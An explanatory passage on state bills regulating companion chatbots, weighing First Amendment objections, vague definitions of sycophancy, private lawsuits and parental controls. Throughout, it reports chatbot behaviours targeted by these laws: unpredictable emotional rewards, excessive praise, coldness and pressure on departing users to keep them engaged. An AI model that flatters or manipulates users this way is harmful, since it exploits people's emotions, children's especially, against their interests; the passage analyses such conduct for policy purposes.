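The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that California's original clause would violate the First Amendment. Courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, requiring the government to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting them for all users, especially adults. Even under a rule about timing, officials would have to read the replies to decide which ones were rewards, so the rule might not be neutral about content.

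The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, defended the clause on the grounds that other digital products had long used "variable reward" mechanisms to increase engagement, often at the expense of mental health. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it relies on an analogy with other products, and the experiment on social media likes described earlier didn't test whether unpredictability mattered.

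The Assembly committee's staff answered the constitutional objection in their analysis of SB 1119, arguing that the government can restrict an AI system operating on its own because its output isn't a person's expression. In a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Character.AI user, a Florida judge rejected the company's First Amendment defence and let the case proceed. The parties then settled, so the constitutional question remains open.

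If courts accept the staff's argument, a writer's instructions for a jealous character would have a stronger claim to be protected speech than moodiness that emerged from training. But the instructions would also make it easier to prove what the company intended, while the moodiness might fall outside a law like Oregon's because nobody intended it.

Industry groups also object to vague terms. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's definition of sycophancy subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar problem with Washington's law, which doesn't define "excessive praise" and could cover ordinary reminders to continue a conversation. The objection is a good one, and Oregon's list of forbidden replies to departing users shows that a law can be more precise.

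TechNet and its allies opposed letting individuals sue under SB 243, arguing that a trivial glitch could make a company liable. That worry is somewhat justified for volatility, because if each cold reply counted as a separate violation, 50 of them would cost a company $50,000 at $1,000 each.

ITIF rejects the comparison with addiction, saying current research doesn't support it. It would rather require parental controls over rewards and other features, since a feature that harms one child may help another. Controls would work reasonably well for points and streaks, which a parent can see and switch off, but less well for a companion whose coldness appears only in private conversations, unless the company measured it and told parents.

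Some child-safety advocates want to go much further than banning unpredictable rewards. CFT, a California teachers' union, asked legislators to prohibit companies from programming companion chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Such a ban would not require anyone to prove that a chatbot followed an unpredictable reward schedule or to define what counts as a reward, but it would also take away the steady warmth that some teenagers say comforts them.
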